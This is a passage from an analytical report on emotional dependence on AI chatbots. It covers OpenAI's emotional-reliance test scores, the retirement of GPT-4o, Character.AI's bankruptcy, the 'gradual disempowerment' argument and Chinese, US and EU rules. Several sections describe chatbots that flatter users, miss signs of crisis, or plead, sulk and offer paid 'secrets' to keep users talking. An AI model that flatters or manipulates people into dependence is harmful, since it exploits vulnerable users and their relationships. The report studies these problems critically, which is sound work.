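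Experts could check the estimate by reading some of the conversations. In the example, if they read the conversations of 400 flagged users, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. Finding out how many affected users the detector misses is much harder. Only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is affected, so the experts would have to read the conversations of some 66,000 people to find ten. They would also need a way to protect those people's privacy.

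### Good replies and dependent users

Someone might tell ChatGPT every night that nobody else understands her. If the model encouraged her to call a friend each time, every reply would pass the test. But if she never calls anyone, she may be growing more dependent on ChatGPT.

The trial gives some reason to worry about this. Fang and colleagues found that the text version gave the most empathetic replies and reminded people of the value of human connection most often, in about 23% of its messages. Yet among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those who typed ended up slightly more dependent than those who spoke. This shows that a version of ChatGPT can give more of the replies a grader would like without its users becoming less dependent, though it doesn't show that the reminders failed, because text and voice differ in many other ways.

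A release test is still worth having because it can catch a model that tells people to abandon their friends. Such a model is dangerous whether or not anyone has measured its effect. To find out whether better replies reduce dependence, OpenAI would have to follow users who receive those replies and compare them with users who don't.

### The scores since October 2025

Emotional reliance has remained in OpenAI's tests, but the tests have changed. The table gives scores from three cards.

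| Card | Test conversations | Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5, August version | 50.7% |
| October 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5, October version | 97.6% |
| November 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5, August version | 68.8% |
| November 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5, October version | 98.6% |
| November 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% |
| August 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
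| August 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | 96.5% |
| August 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 98.9% |
| August 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1% |

The August version of GPT-5 scored 18 points higher in the November card than in the October card, so scores from different cards are not comparable. In the November card, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about four times as often as the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that early measurements in live use also pointed to a decline, though with low confidence. OpenAI considers the score when deciding whether to release a model, but it released this one anyway and promised to investigate.

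OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.2, did better. Early in 2026 the company added simulated conversations, partly because models were scoring close to the maximum on some older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the older tests graded only the last reply in fixed conversations, many of which were long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. In the new tests, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and the grader checks every reply. This can reveal when a model starts well but gives in after prolonged pleading, though it doesn't measure how the conversation affects a real person.

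Small differences in these scores can add up over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes Sol's 96.1% as comparable to its predecessor's 98.9%, since the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real and failures occur independently, the chance that a 20-reply conversation contains no failure fell from 80% to 45%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the drop smaller. Experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies.

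In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no significant change from the models they replaced. OpenAI tests voice models separately, and it reported that its new one passed 91% of the time on artificial prompts, up from 72% for the old one. On difficult prompts from real use, the new model scored 82% and the old one 88%, a difference OpenAI says was not statistically significant.

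### Break reminders and routing

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. These reminders are easy to add and do little harm when they aren't needed, but OpenAI has published no results showing that they reduce dependence. They may also miss many of the people they are meant for. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so he might seldom have seen a reminder that appeared only after, say, an hour. Someone who opens ChatGPT 40 times a day for two minutes at a time would never see such a reminder. Several governments have nonetheless made reminders compulsory for some services.

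Routing means passing a sensitive conversation to a model that OpenAI considers safer. eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* reports that by October 2025 this included models that reason at length before answering. Whether routing helps with emotional reliance depends on which models are compared. In figures OpenAI published that November, the reasoning version of GPT-5 passed the emotional reliance test 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the August version of the ordinary model and 98.6% for the October version. After the October update, routing attached users to that reasoning model would probably have made the replies worse.

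Routing also depends on a detector. With the error rates in the example above, nearly four in five people whose conversations moved to another model would have shown no unhealthy attachment. That may be acceptable if they only wait a little longer for an answer, but not if they lose a model they have good reason to prefer. The switch itself could upset those who are attached. In a survey of 4,076 users by Phang and colleagues, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. OpenAI later saw much stronger reactions when it retired GPT-4o.

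### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can examine the early studies more easily than the later tests. OpenAI and MIT registered the trial's questions in advance, and anyone can download the prompts behind the 25 classifiers and run them on conversations that users donate. The 0.15% figure and the 80% fall in live use come from private conversations that only OpenAI can search. The company also keeps the clinicians' test conversations for internal use.

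Researchers can write their own simulated conversations and run them on OpenAI's models through its API. Such tests would show whether a model encourages attachment, but ChatGPT adds memory, routing and reminders that the API may lack. A model could therefore do well in these tests while ChatGPT does badly, or the reverse.

The most useful check would be another trial, in which OpenAI randomly gives some consenting users a model that does more to encourage outside relationships, and independent researchers measure all participants' dependence before the change and six months later. Given the spread of scores in the first trial, they would need about 840 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points on the five-point scale. But if only 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, a random sample of 1,680 people would include two or three such users, so the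 researchers would have to recruit mainly among people who already use ChatGPT heavily or consider it a friend.

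## The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI can use a release test to stop a model that encourages unhealthy attachment before anyone uses it. Once people are attached, the company has to correct or withdraw the model over their objections, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew its most flattering version in April 2025.

### Removal, return and retirement

| Date | What OpenAI did |
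|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Promised, after protests, to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its Plus plan |
| 12 August 2025 | Restored it for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it, except from custom chatbots belonging to business and education customers |
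| 3 April 2026 | Ended that exception |

OpenAI gave no transition period when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Existing conversations reopened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own programs through OpenAI's API, and the company left that access in place in February too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for work had been a mistake, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

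OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. By January it had made newer models warmer and more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a further reason from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's harmful effects were hard to contain and that they wanted to move people to safer models. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

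The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following because only paying users could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The Decoder estimated that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around its behaviour. About 6% did both, so roughly a third of the posts expressed at least one of the two. These percentages are shares of posts, which came from only 381 accounts. The sample excludes people who switched to GPT-5 without complaint.

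The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have added to the anger. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to demand rights for users (28% compared with 15%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% demanded rights. Letting people choose when to switch might therefore have prevented some of the protest, although they would still have missed the model once it was gone.

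Attachment may also vary by country. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts on X from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but people who post on X in Japanese may differ in other ways from those who post in English.

Many users complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times on each of three models. An automated grader scored every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). When the scripted user was a minor who self-harmed,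 GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The protesters may still have noticed a real change. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, and a scripted conversation cannot reproduce a year of shared jokes. Two models can also be equally empathetic and still feel very different to someone who knows one of them well.

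### Does dependence keep flawed models in service?

Naito argues that attachment makes a model more expensive to correct or withdraw, so a developer may keep it longer than it should. Let H be the extra harm the model does each month compared with its replacement, k the share of that harm the developer bears, and R the monthly revenue it would lose by withdrawing the model. On financial grounds alone, the developer withdraws it only when

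k × H > R

Suppose 100,000 subscribers would cancel their $20 monthly plans if the model were retired, so the developer would lose $2 million a month in revenue (R). If the model does $5 million of extra harm a month and the developer bears a fifth of it through lawsuits and lost reputation, keeping the model costs the developer $1 million a month. The developer will keep the model in service until its share of the harm exceeds 40%, or $2 million a month.

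The events of August 2025 fit this argument well. A week before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Within about a day of removing GPT-4o, it still promised to restore the model, and it kept it available for another six months.

But OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. The lawsuits probably increased the share of the harm that OpenAI expected to bear, and warmer successors probably reduced the number of people who would cancel. Falling use alone would not explain the retirement in the formula, because harm and lost revenue would shrink together. But running an old model also has fixed costs, which are harder to justify for fewer users.

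OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users. According to its *Model Release Notes*, from October 2025 ChatGPT also passed sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 if the user had chosen a model that doesn't reason at length, which would include GPT-4o. Dependence delayed the model's withdrawal, but OpenAI could still limit some of the harm in the meantime.

Another reply is that loyal users may have had good reasons for their loyalty. One told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. Others found it better for fiction or liked its style. An angry post could come from someone with a considered preference for the model or from someone who can't cope without it, and only the second is dependent in the sense used here. Researchers could tell them apart by following both for several months after the retirement, but Lai's and Naito's data end within days of the first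 removal.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns of dependence on a far larger scale. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. Companies and states that keep people involved lose to competitors that don't, and a company that no longer needs workers can also use its profits to influence the government.

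Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Part of their argument is that AI can offer endless affection and patience as a companion, and that people who avoid it may be left out as more of social life passes through it.

GPT-4o is only weak evidence for this. Its users won it back because OpenAI wanted their subscriptions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence. The model's later retirement doesn't show that society could manage with less AI, since most of its users moved to another OpenAI model.

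*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has continued so far, but for the scenario to come true, people would also have to keep handing over decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends measuring that handover directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how common and deep people's relationships with it become.

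### Grief after earlier withdrawals

Users of dedicated companion services had already gone through similar losses. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate closed. Lai summarises a study of the closure by Jaime Banks, in which some people described the loss as a death and others as a deletion or departure. Some thought of their companion as portable and tried to recreate it on another service, but others thought it belonged to the app and could not be moved.

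Replika, another companion app, stayed open but removed erotic role-play in 2023. Users described this change, too, as their companion's death, although they could still talk to a character with the same name. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls such grief ambiguous because the relationship has no clear end. GPT-4o's users were in much the same position when their old conversations continued with a new model.

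Studies of these events show that severe distress occurs, but not how often. They mostly rely on people who posted in public or volunteered to talk, who were probably more upset than the average user. They may also miss some distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) suggests that people hide this kind of grief because they expect others to judge them for it. OpenAI could have got a better estimate by promising anonymity to a random sample of GPT-4o's remaining users and surveying them before and after 13 February.

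Grief also doesn't prove that a companion was harmful, since people grieve for good friends. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations that adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, another companion service. They found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance in 63% of the conversations but visible harm in only 10.5%. Some harm would not be visible in a transcript, but the gap is a reason not to assume that every attached user has been harmed.

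### Character.AI's bankruptcy

OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, whereas Character.AI's users risked losing their companions because the company was running out of money. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. The company warned that it might have to shut down if it found no buyer.

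On 2 December it announced a sale of the app to Smirks and Pangs, a new company, for about $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of its technology. Adult users would keep their accounts and characters. A judge is due to consider the sales from 7 December.

Even if the judge approves, the service's future is uncertain. The cash price equals only about three months of the losses. Covering the losses would take about 70 cents more a month from every monthly user, or about $14 more a month from each payer if only one in twenty were willing. The most willing would probably include those who find it hardest to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, describes how attachment gives a platform power over its users. One user said that a character recreated elsewhere "would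 not feel like the same companion I had known".

The sale also forces a choice between continuity and privacy, because a character cannot remember a user unless the new owner receives their conversations, which may mention abuse, self-harm or sex. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, they warned that the proposed contract did not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy promises or deletion requests. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. For adults, the fairest solution would be to ask each user before the transfer whether to move or delete their conversations.

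### Notice and gradual change

OpenAI gave no notice of GPT-4o's retirement in August 2025 and only 15 days' notice in January 2026. It has since given 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for its reasoning model o3. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues for at least several months, except where a model could cause a catastrophe. But a long notice period leaves vulnerable people exposed to a flawed model for longer. A developer could reduce this problem by closing the model to new users as soon as it announces the retirement, so that nobody else becomes attached to it.

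Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period in which both models are available. The six months after GPT-4o's return were such a period, and OpenAI used them to make the newer models friendlier. This probably made the switch easier for many people, but a successor warm enough to satisfy everyone who loved GPT-4o might be just as hard to withdraw.

### Exports and preserved models

Character.AI lets users download their data, but Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (2026) warns that another chatbot may not be able to import it or reproduce a character's behaviour. An export is therefore more useful to a novelist who needs her drafts than to someone who misses a companion. One GPT-4o user wrote of the character he called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Keeping a second supplier ready, as a business can, would probably not have helped him.

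Lai suggests archives and optional access to old models. A read-only archive is cheap and safe. Continued access preserves the companion along with its faults. People who use GPT-4o through the API may also lose protections that ChatGPT adds, such as routing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions by February 2026. If OpenAI published the model for anyone to run, nobody would have to lose it again, but OpenAI could never correct or withdraw it.

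### Acting before people are attached

Developers could warn new users that a character may change or disappear. This is easy to do, but people may forget the warning long before it matters. Naito's proposal to measure attachment before and during deployment is more promising. A developer could ask a sample of users every month how they would feel if the model disappeared, and fix or replace a flawed model while few users would mind the change. The developer would still need a reason to act on the answers, since strong attachment also keeps customers paying.

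None of these measures helps if a company cannot pay for its servers. Regulators could require companion services to set aside enough money to keep running for 60 days after they fail, so that users have time to save their conversations and find other support. At the rate Character.AI was losing money, this would have required $16 million to $18 million, and more if subscribers had stopped paying when they heard it was closing. Governments can also interrupt these relationships, as China may have done with the companion rules that took effect in July 2026, described in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Users of a service that closes because of a new law would need the same 60 days.

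## Rules against emotional dependence in China, the United States and Europe

China's rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence in users of any age. Around the same date, three of the country's best-known chatbots removed the characters their users had created, although the rules did not require it. American states have mostly regulated narrower dangers, such as conversations about suicide, and the European Commission has proposed a rule on dependence that would protect only minors.

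### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the rules, known as the Interim Measures, in April 2026. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains a Japanese translation of all 32 articles. The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, and education and research tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. When the draft came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text still doesn't define how long or how emotional an interaction must be for the rules to apply.

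Article 8 bans inducing dependence, but its wording allows two readings. In the Japanese translation, a provider breaks the rule if it panders to users so much that it both induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats harm to relationships as an alternative, so inducing dependence would be enough. On the first reading, regulators would also have to show that a user's friendships or family life had suffered, which is much harder.

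Article 10 also prohibits providers from setting dependence, control over users' minds or the replacement of social contact as goals of the service. But a company that trains its characters to keep people talking can always claim that it only meant to satisfy its customers.

The practical duties are clearer. Providers must tell every user that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. When a user asks to leave, by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, so a character may not answer "Please stay a little longer".

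Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer any other companion service to a child under 14. They must also build a mode for minors that has time limits and reminders of reality and lets parents receive alerts, block characters and limit spending. If a user's life appears to be in danger, providers must step in and call a guardian or emergency contact, whatever the user's age.

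A provider must send regulators a safety assessment when it launches a companion service, adds companion features, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers crisis handling, complaints, and users' ages and hours of use. As Just Security points out, it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, so a provider could probably complete it without measuring dependence.

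Under the Chinese rules, where no other law sets a penalty, fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if someone has been physically harmed. *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (北京日报, 2026) reports that the companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025. The largest fine equals about ten hours of revenue at that rate, so companies have more reason to fear the regulators' power to shut a service down.

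### Why the custom characters disappeared

Doubao, owned by ByteDance, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had 166 million. Both let people create a character with its own name, personality and voice. On 3 July, Doubao announced that these characters would go offline on 15 July and that users would not be able to view or recover their data after 15 October. Qwen closed its characters on the same day as Doubao, and Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its own on 30 June.

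The Measures do not ban custom characters for adults. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), a report for Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who thinks the companies were worried about characters that began as tools and gradually became companions. Users had created too many characters to check one by one, so the companies closed the whole feature to be safe. The technology analyst Tian Feng adds that Shanghai's regulators had already removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. For a company that expects to earn its money from office tools, removing the feature was the cheapest way to comply.

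ByteDance did not leave the companion business. It directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns.

Just Security reports that some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a partner they had talked to daily for two years. Some parents of small children were relieved. The grief resembles what users of Replika and GPT-4o described, and as in those cases, the companies gave little warning. Article 20 requires advance notice of a closure where possible but sets no minimum period, and Doubao's users had 12 days' notice.

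### Did dependence fall?

Many users looked for other apps where they could recreate their characters. They discussed how to reproduce a character's personality and get round the new app's restrictions, while rival companies bought advertisements to attract them.

More than a month after the rules took effect, Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* reported interviews with two young users. A 16-year-old who had occasionally confided in a Doubao character stopped using the service when the feature closed. A 20-year-old student who had grown attached to a character on a companion app still used the app, which now showed her how long she chatted each day. These anecdotes don't show whether dependence fell.

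A fall in user numbers would not show that dependence had fallen. Suppose 100 people regularly talked to custom characters, and ten of them were dependent. After the characters are shut down, 70 of the 90 casual users stop, and all ten dependent users move to another app. The total number of users falls by 70%, but all ten are still dependent, and their new app may be designed to do more to keep them using it.

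A survey would be more informative. In 2025, the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) reports that almost half turned to AI when something troubled them and about a fifth preferred to talk only to AI. Researchers could repeat the survey and compare pupils who had used the closed features with those who hadn't. Regulators could also publish the figures on hours of use that they will receive in the safety assessments.

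Compliance was patchy at first, so an early survey might find little change. Just before the rules took effect, *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (何, 2026) reported tests of ten companion apps for Southern Metropolis Daily. All ten had a mode for minors, but none completely prevented simulated intimate relationships. Two days after the rules took effect, 北京日报 described labels so faint that readers could easily miss them.

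The same article gives an example of a prompt that can undermine a time reminder. After about ten exchanges with a character on Xingye, the reporter saw a message that a file of new secrets had appeared, which cost about 4 yuan to open. The education scholar Yao Rong, whom 钟 quotes, argues that pop-ups and a mode for minors are not enough to fulfil a company's duty, and that regulators also need to examine whether the design pushes people to keep talking. Zhang sees a more basic difficulty in the lack of any measurable threshold for "inducing" dependence or for stepping in.

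### California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, deals mainly with deception and self-harm. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have procedures to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must add safeguards against sexually explicit material and suggest a break every three hours. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* notes that from July 2027 operators must also report annually on how they prevent self-harm. New York's law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

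Neither law contains China's general ban on making adults dependent. An operator in California could apparently comply fully while a lonely adult talked to its chatbot for ten hours a day. The two states enforce their laws mostly through lawsuits and penalties after something has gone wrong, whereas China requires an assessment before launch. American enforcement may come too late for the first victims, but it gives companies less reason to remove a whole feature abruptly out of uncertainty about what regulators will accept.

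Other American lawmakers have moved closer to regulating dependence itself, at least for minors. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 target reward loops and messages in which a character acts as if the user had abandoned it. A bill in the House of Representatives would require developers to regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

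### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve it and may change it. *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) explains how Article 14 would add to existing law. Italy's data protection authority has already acted against Replika over its handling of data and poor age checks. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but to use that ban, regulators have to establish that a system distorted people's behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Article 14 would let them act against the design itself.

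Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships if these are likely to make minors emotionally dependent. They would have to test for risks before release, and all but small companies would have to monitor for harm afterwards. Parents would control access for children under 13. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not turn on automatically or encourage minors to use it. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

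Unlike the Chinese rules, these duties would apply to general chatbots as well as companions. A student may start by asking a study assistant about chemistry and end up confiding in it every night. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also concludes that policy should cover both kinds of product, because the risks come from technology they share.

The word "likely" makes Article 14 difficult to apply. Zarkos describes an experiment in which 284 adolescents, each taking part with a parent, compared two styles of chatbot reply. The adolescents felt closer to the more personal style and trusted it more. This is evidence that design affects first impressions, but a provider would need months of observation to learn whether a design creates dependence. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*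 that the effect may also differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

### Should a companion forget?

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using anything a minor told them in earlier conversations, or anything they inferred from it. The Commission reasons that lasting memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. Such memory can also make a companion seem to know the child.

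Roeingh objects that forgetting may remove a safeguard. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and the chatbot has no record of them by morning, it may miss how serious the next message is. The proposal allows for this by exempting information necessary for safety. But the provider has to decide what to keep before it knows what the child will say next, so it may delete a remark that seems trivial but becomes important days later.

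One solution would be to let a separate monitoring program, but not the character, read the safety record. The program could still raise an alarm, but the character could not mention last week's quarrel or claim to have missed the child. This would preserve most of the safeguard, though the company would still hold a file on the child's worst moments.

It is also uncertain how much attachment would fall if chatbots forgot past conversations, since the flattering chatbot in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues won people over without any memory. Memory may matter more over years, or to children, but the Commission should test this before relying on it.

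### Recognising dependence in conversations

A rule against dependence can be applied only if someone can recognise dependence. Nguyen and colleagues tried to make this possible with a taxonomy that separates 14 user behaviours linked to emotional overreliance from 35 harms to the user, to particular relationships or to wider social life. Five researchers then labelled the 114 donated conversations from Character.AI and Replika, message by message, and kept the labels that a majority supported.

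The 72 conversations (63.2%) with signs of overreliance each contained at least one of the 14 behaviours. The table shows some of them.

| What the user did | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shared private matters | 35 |
| Trusted its personal advice | 22 |
| Depended on it for comfort | 16 |
| Let it judge emotional questions | 13 |
| Claimed that only the AI could meet their needs | 5 |
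| Expressed no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returned compulsively | 1 |

Most of the 63.2% comes from the top rows of this table, where the behaviour can be harmless. For example, one user was counted as treating the AI as a genuine companion after asking about its "life as a spy". The last three rows, which are closest to the exclusive and compulsive use that lawmakers worry about, cover at most 11 conversations, or about 10%. A regulator who treated every listed behaviour as a violation would have to act against most companion conversations.

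Twelve conversations (10.5%) contained visible harm, most commonly negative emotion, which included frustration when a character gave an unhelpful answer. Dependency is also listed as a harm, although it is close to one of the 14 behaviours. The researchers report that emotional dependence often occurred together with harm, but in 11 of the 25 instances the harm was labelled "dependency", so that part of the link is close to true by definition.

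The sample was also limited to English-speaking adults who chose to donate their conversations, and the researchers left out 41 transcripts that were purely role-play. They had usable dates for only 63 people, and half of those people's histories covered less than about two and a half hours, so the study contains little evidence on how dependence develops over months. Its argument for acting on recurring patterns is based mainly on a close reading of the 12 conversations that involved harm, in which several behaviours tended to appear together.

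Waiting for a pattern before acting should still prevent many mistaken warnings. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an ordinary user on 1% of days. Over 30 days, it will flag 26% of ordinary users at least once. If the errors are independent, it will flag only about 0.3% of them on three or more days. A provider that waits for flags on three separate days would therefore warn far fewer users by mistake, while a user who shows real signs of dependence on three days in ten would almost certainly reach the threshold. The benefit is probably smaller in practice because errors cluster. For example, someone who jokes affectionately every night may be wrongly flagged every night.

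Nguyen and colleagues tested whether open models could find the behaviours and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14. But in their test sets, one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full collection, claims that only the AI would do appeared in about one message in 800. If a detector found 95% of these claims and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, 96% of its alarms would be correct on the test sets, but only 11% on the full collection. The models also missed every case of the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and feeling no need for other people.

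For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues want responses to become stronger only as the evidence does. If someone repeatedly asks an AI companion to judge her relationship, the companion could first ask what she thinks. If she begins to treat it as her only support, it could encourage her to consider other sources. They don't think automated detection alone should justify serious steps, such as cutting off access or alerting another person. China's duty to call an emergency contact is easier to defend when a user is suicidal than it would be if the user were only emotionally attached.

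The European memory rule could get in the way of acting on patterns, unless its safety exception covers dependence as well as immediate danger.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A notice that the user is talking to a machine is easy to provide and can correct a false belief. This matters for a small child, or for an elderly person who has taken a character for a real friend. People should not have to find out months later that they were talking to a program.

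Most dependent users probably don't have this false belief. Someone who has designed a character's face and voice knows that it is artificial. In the 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, knowing that advice came from an AI did little to protect people from flattery. Yao suggests that children who talk to a companion for long enough may stop caring whether it is a machine, because they want a response.

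The reminder could even hurt users. One user in the Nguyen study told her companion that she felt sad to be confiding in an AI, because it seemed she had nobody else. She already knew it was an AI, and the thought made her feel more alone. Another user, whose companion had encouraged her to see a therapist, replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Neither case shows that a mandatory notice does harm, since neither user is reported to have been reacting to one. But China's rules require the extra notice for people who show signs of dependence, and they are probably more likely than others to have nobody to turn to.

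Reminders about time are different because they may tell people something they don't know. The student interviewed by Global Times said they helped her keep track of time. But like ChatGPT's break reminders, they miss people who have many short conversations, who would be reached if reminders were based on total daily use.

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning adult users to a notice about AI, a notice about time, an offer to help them contact someone, or nothing. They would need to measure loneliness and dependence several months later and report the results separately for isolated people. Until then, a clear notice at the start of a conversation seems safer than repeated notices while someone is distressed.

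### Bans, design duties and free choice

A ban is attractive mainly because regulators can enforce it without measuring dependence. An inspector can open an app's mode for minors and see whether it offers a virtual partner. A ban also makes most sense for minors, who have less experience of relationships to compare with a character that never refuses them. But minors in China can register with an adult's identity number, and users can turn a general chatbot into a partner through conversation. In Britain, the law firm CMS reports a similar criticism, that plans to restrict chatbots whose main purpose is sexual or romantic could miss companion apps in which users create their own characters.

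ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends starting with parental controls, because families and children differ. These controls help when parents are attentive, but they do less for a teenager who confides in a chatbot because she can't talk to her parents. An alert to her parents could make her situation worse.

Design duties can restrict harmful products without banning the whole category, but they work best when they name particular conduct. A regulator can try to leave 1,000 conversations and count how often the character pleads, sulks or offers a secret, and can check whether it discourages users from seeing friends. A duty to avoid whatever is "likely" to create dependence covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but companies can't know in advance what it forbids. In China, such uncertainty was part of the reason three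 companies removed everything. The EU could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of forbidden tactics and keeping the general duty for clear cases.

For adults, the case for free choice is much stronger. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts the American view that people should decide for themselves how close to get to an AI with China's emphasis on users' vulnerability and social relationships. Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling a relationship overreliance can impose someone else's idea of how people should find comfort. One of their participants said her AI companion had helped keep her alive.

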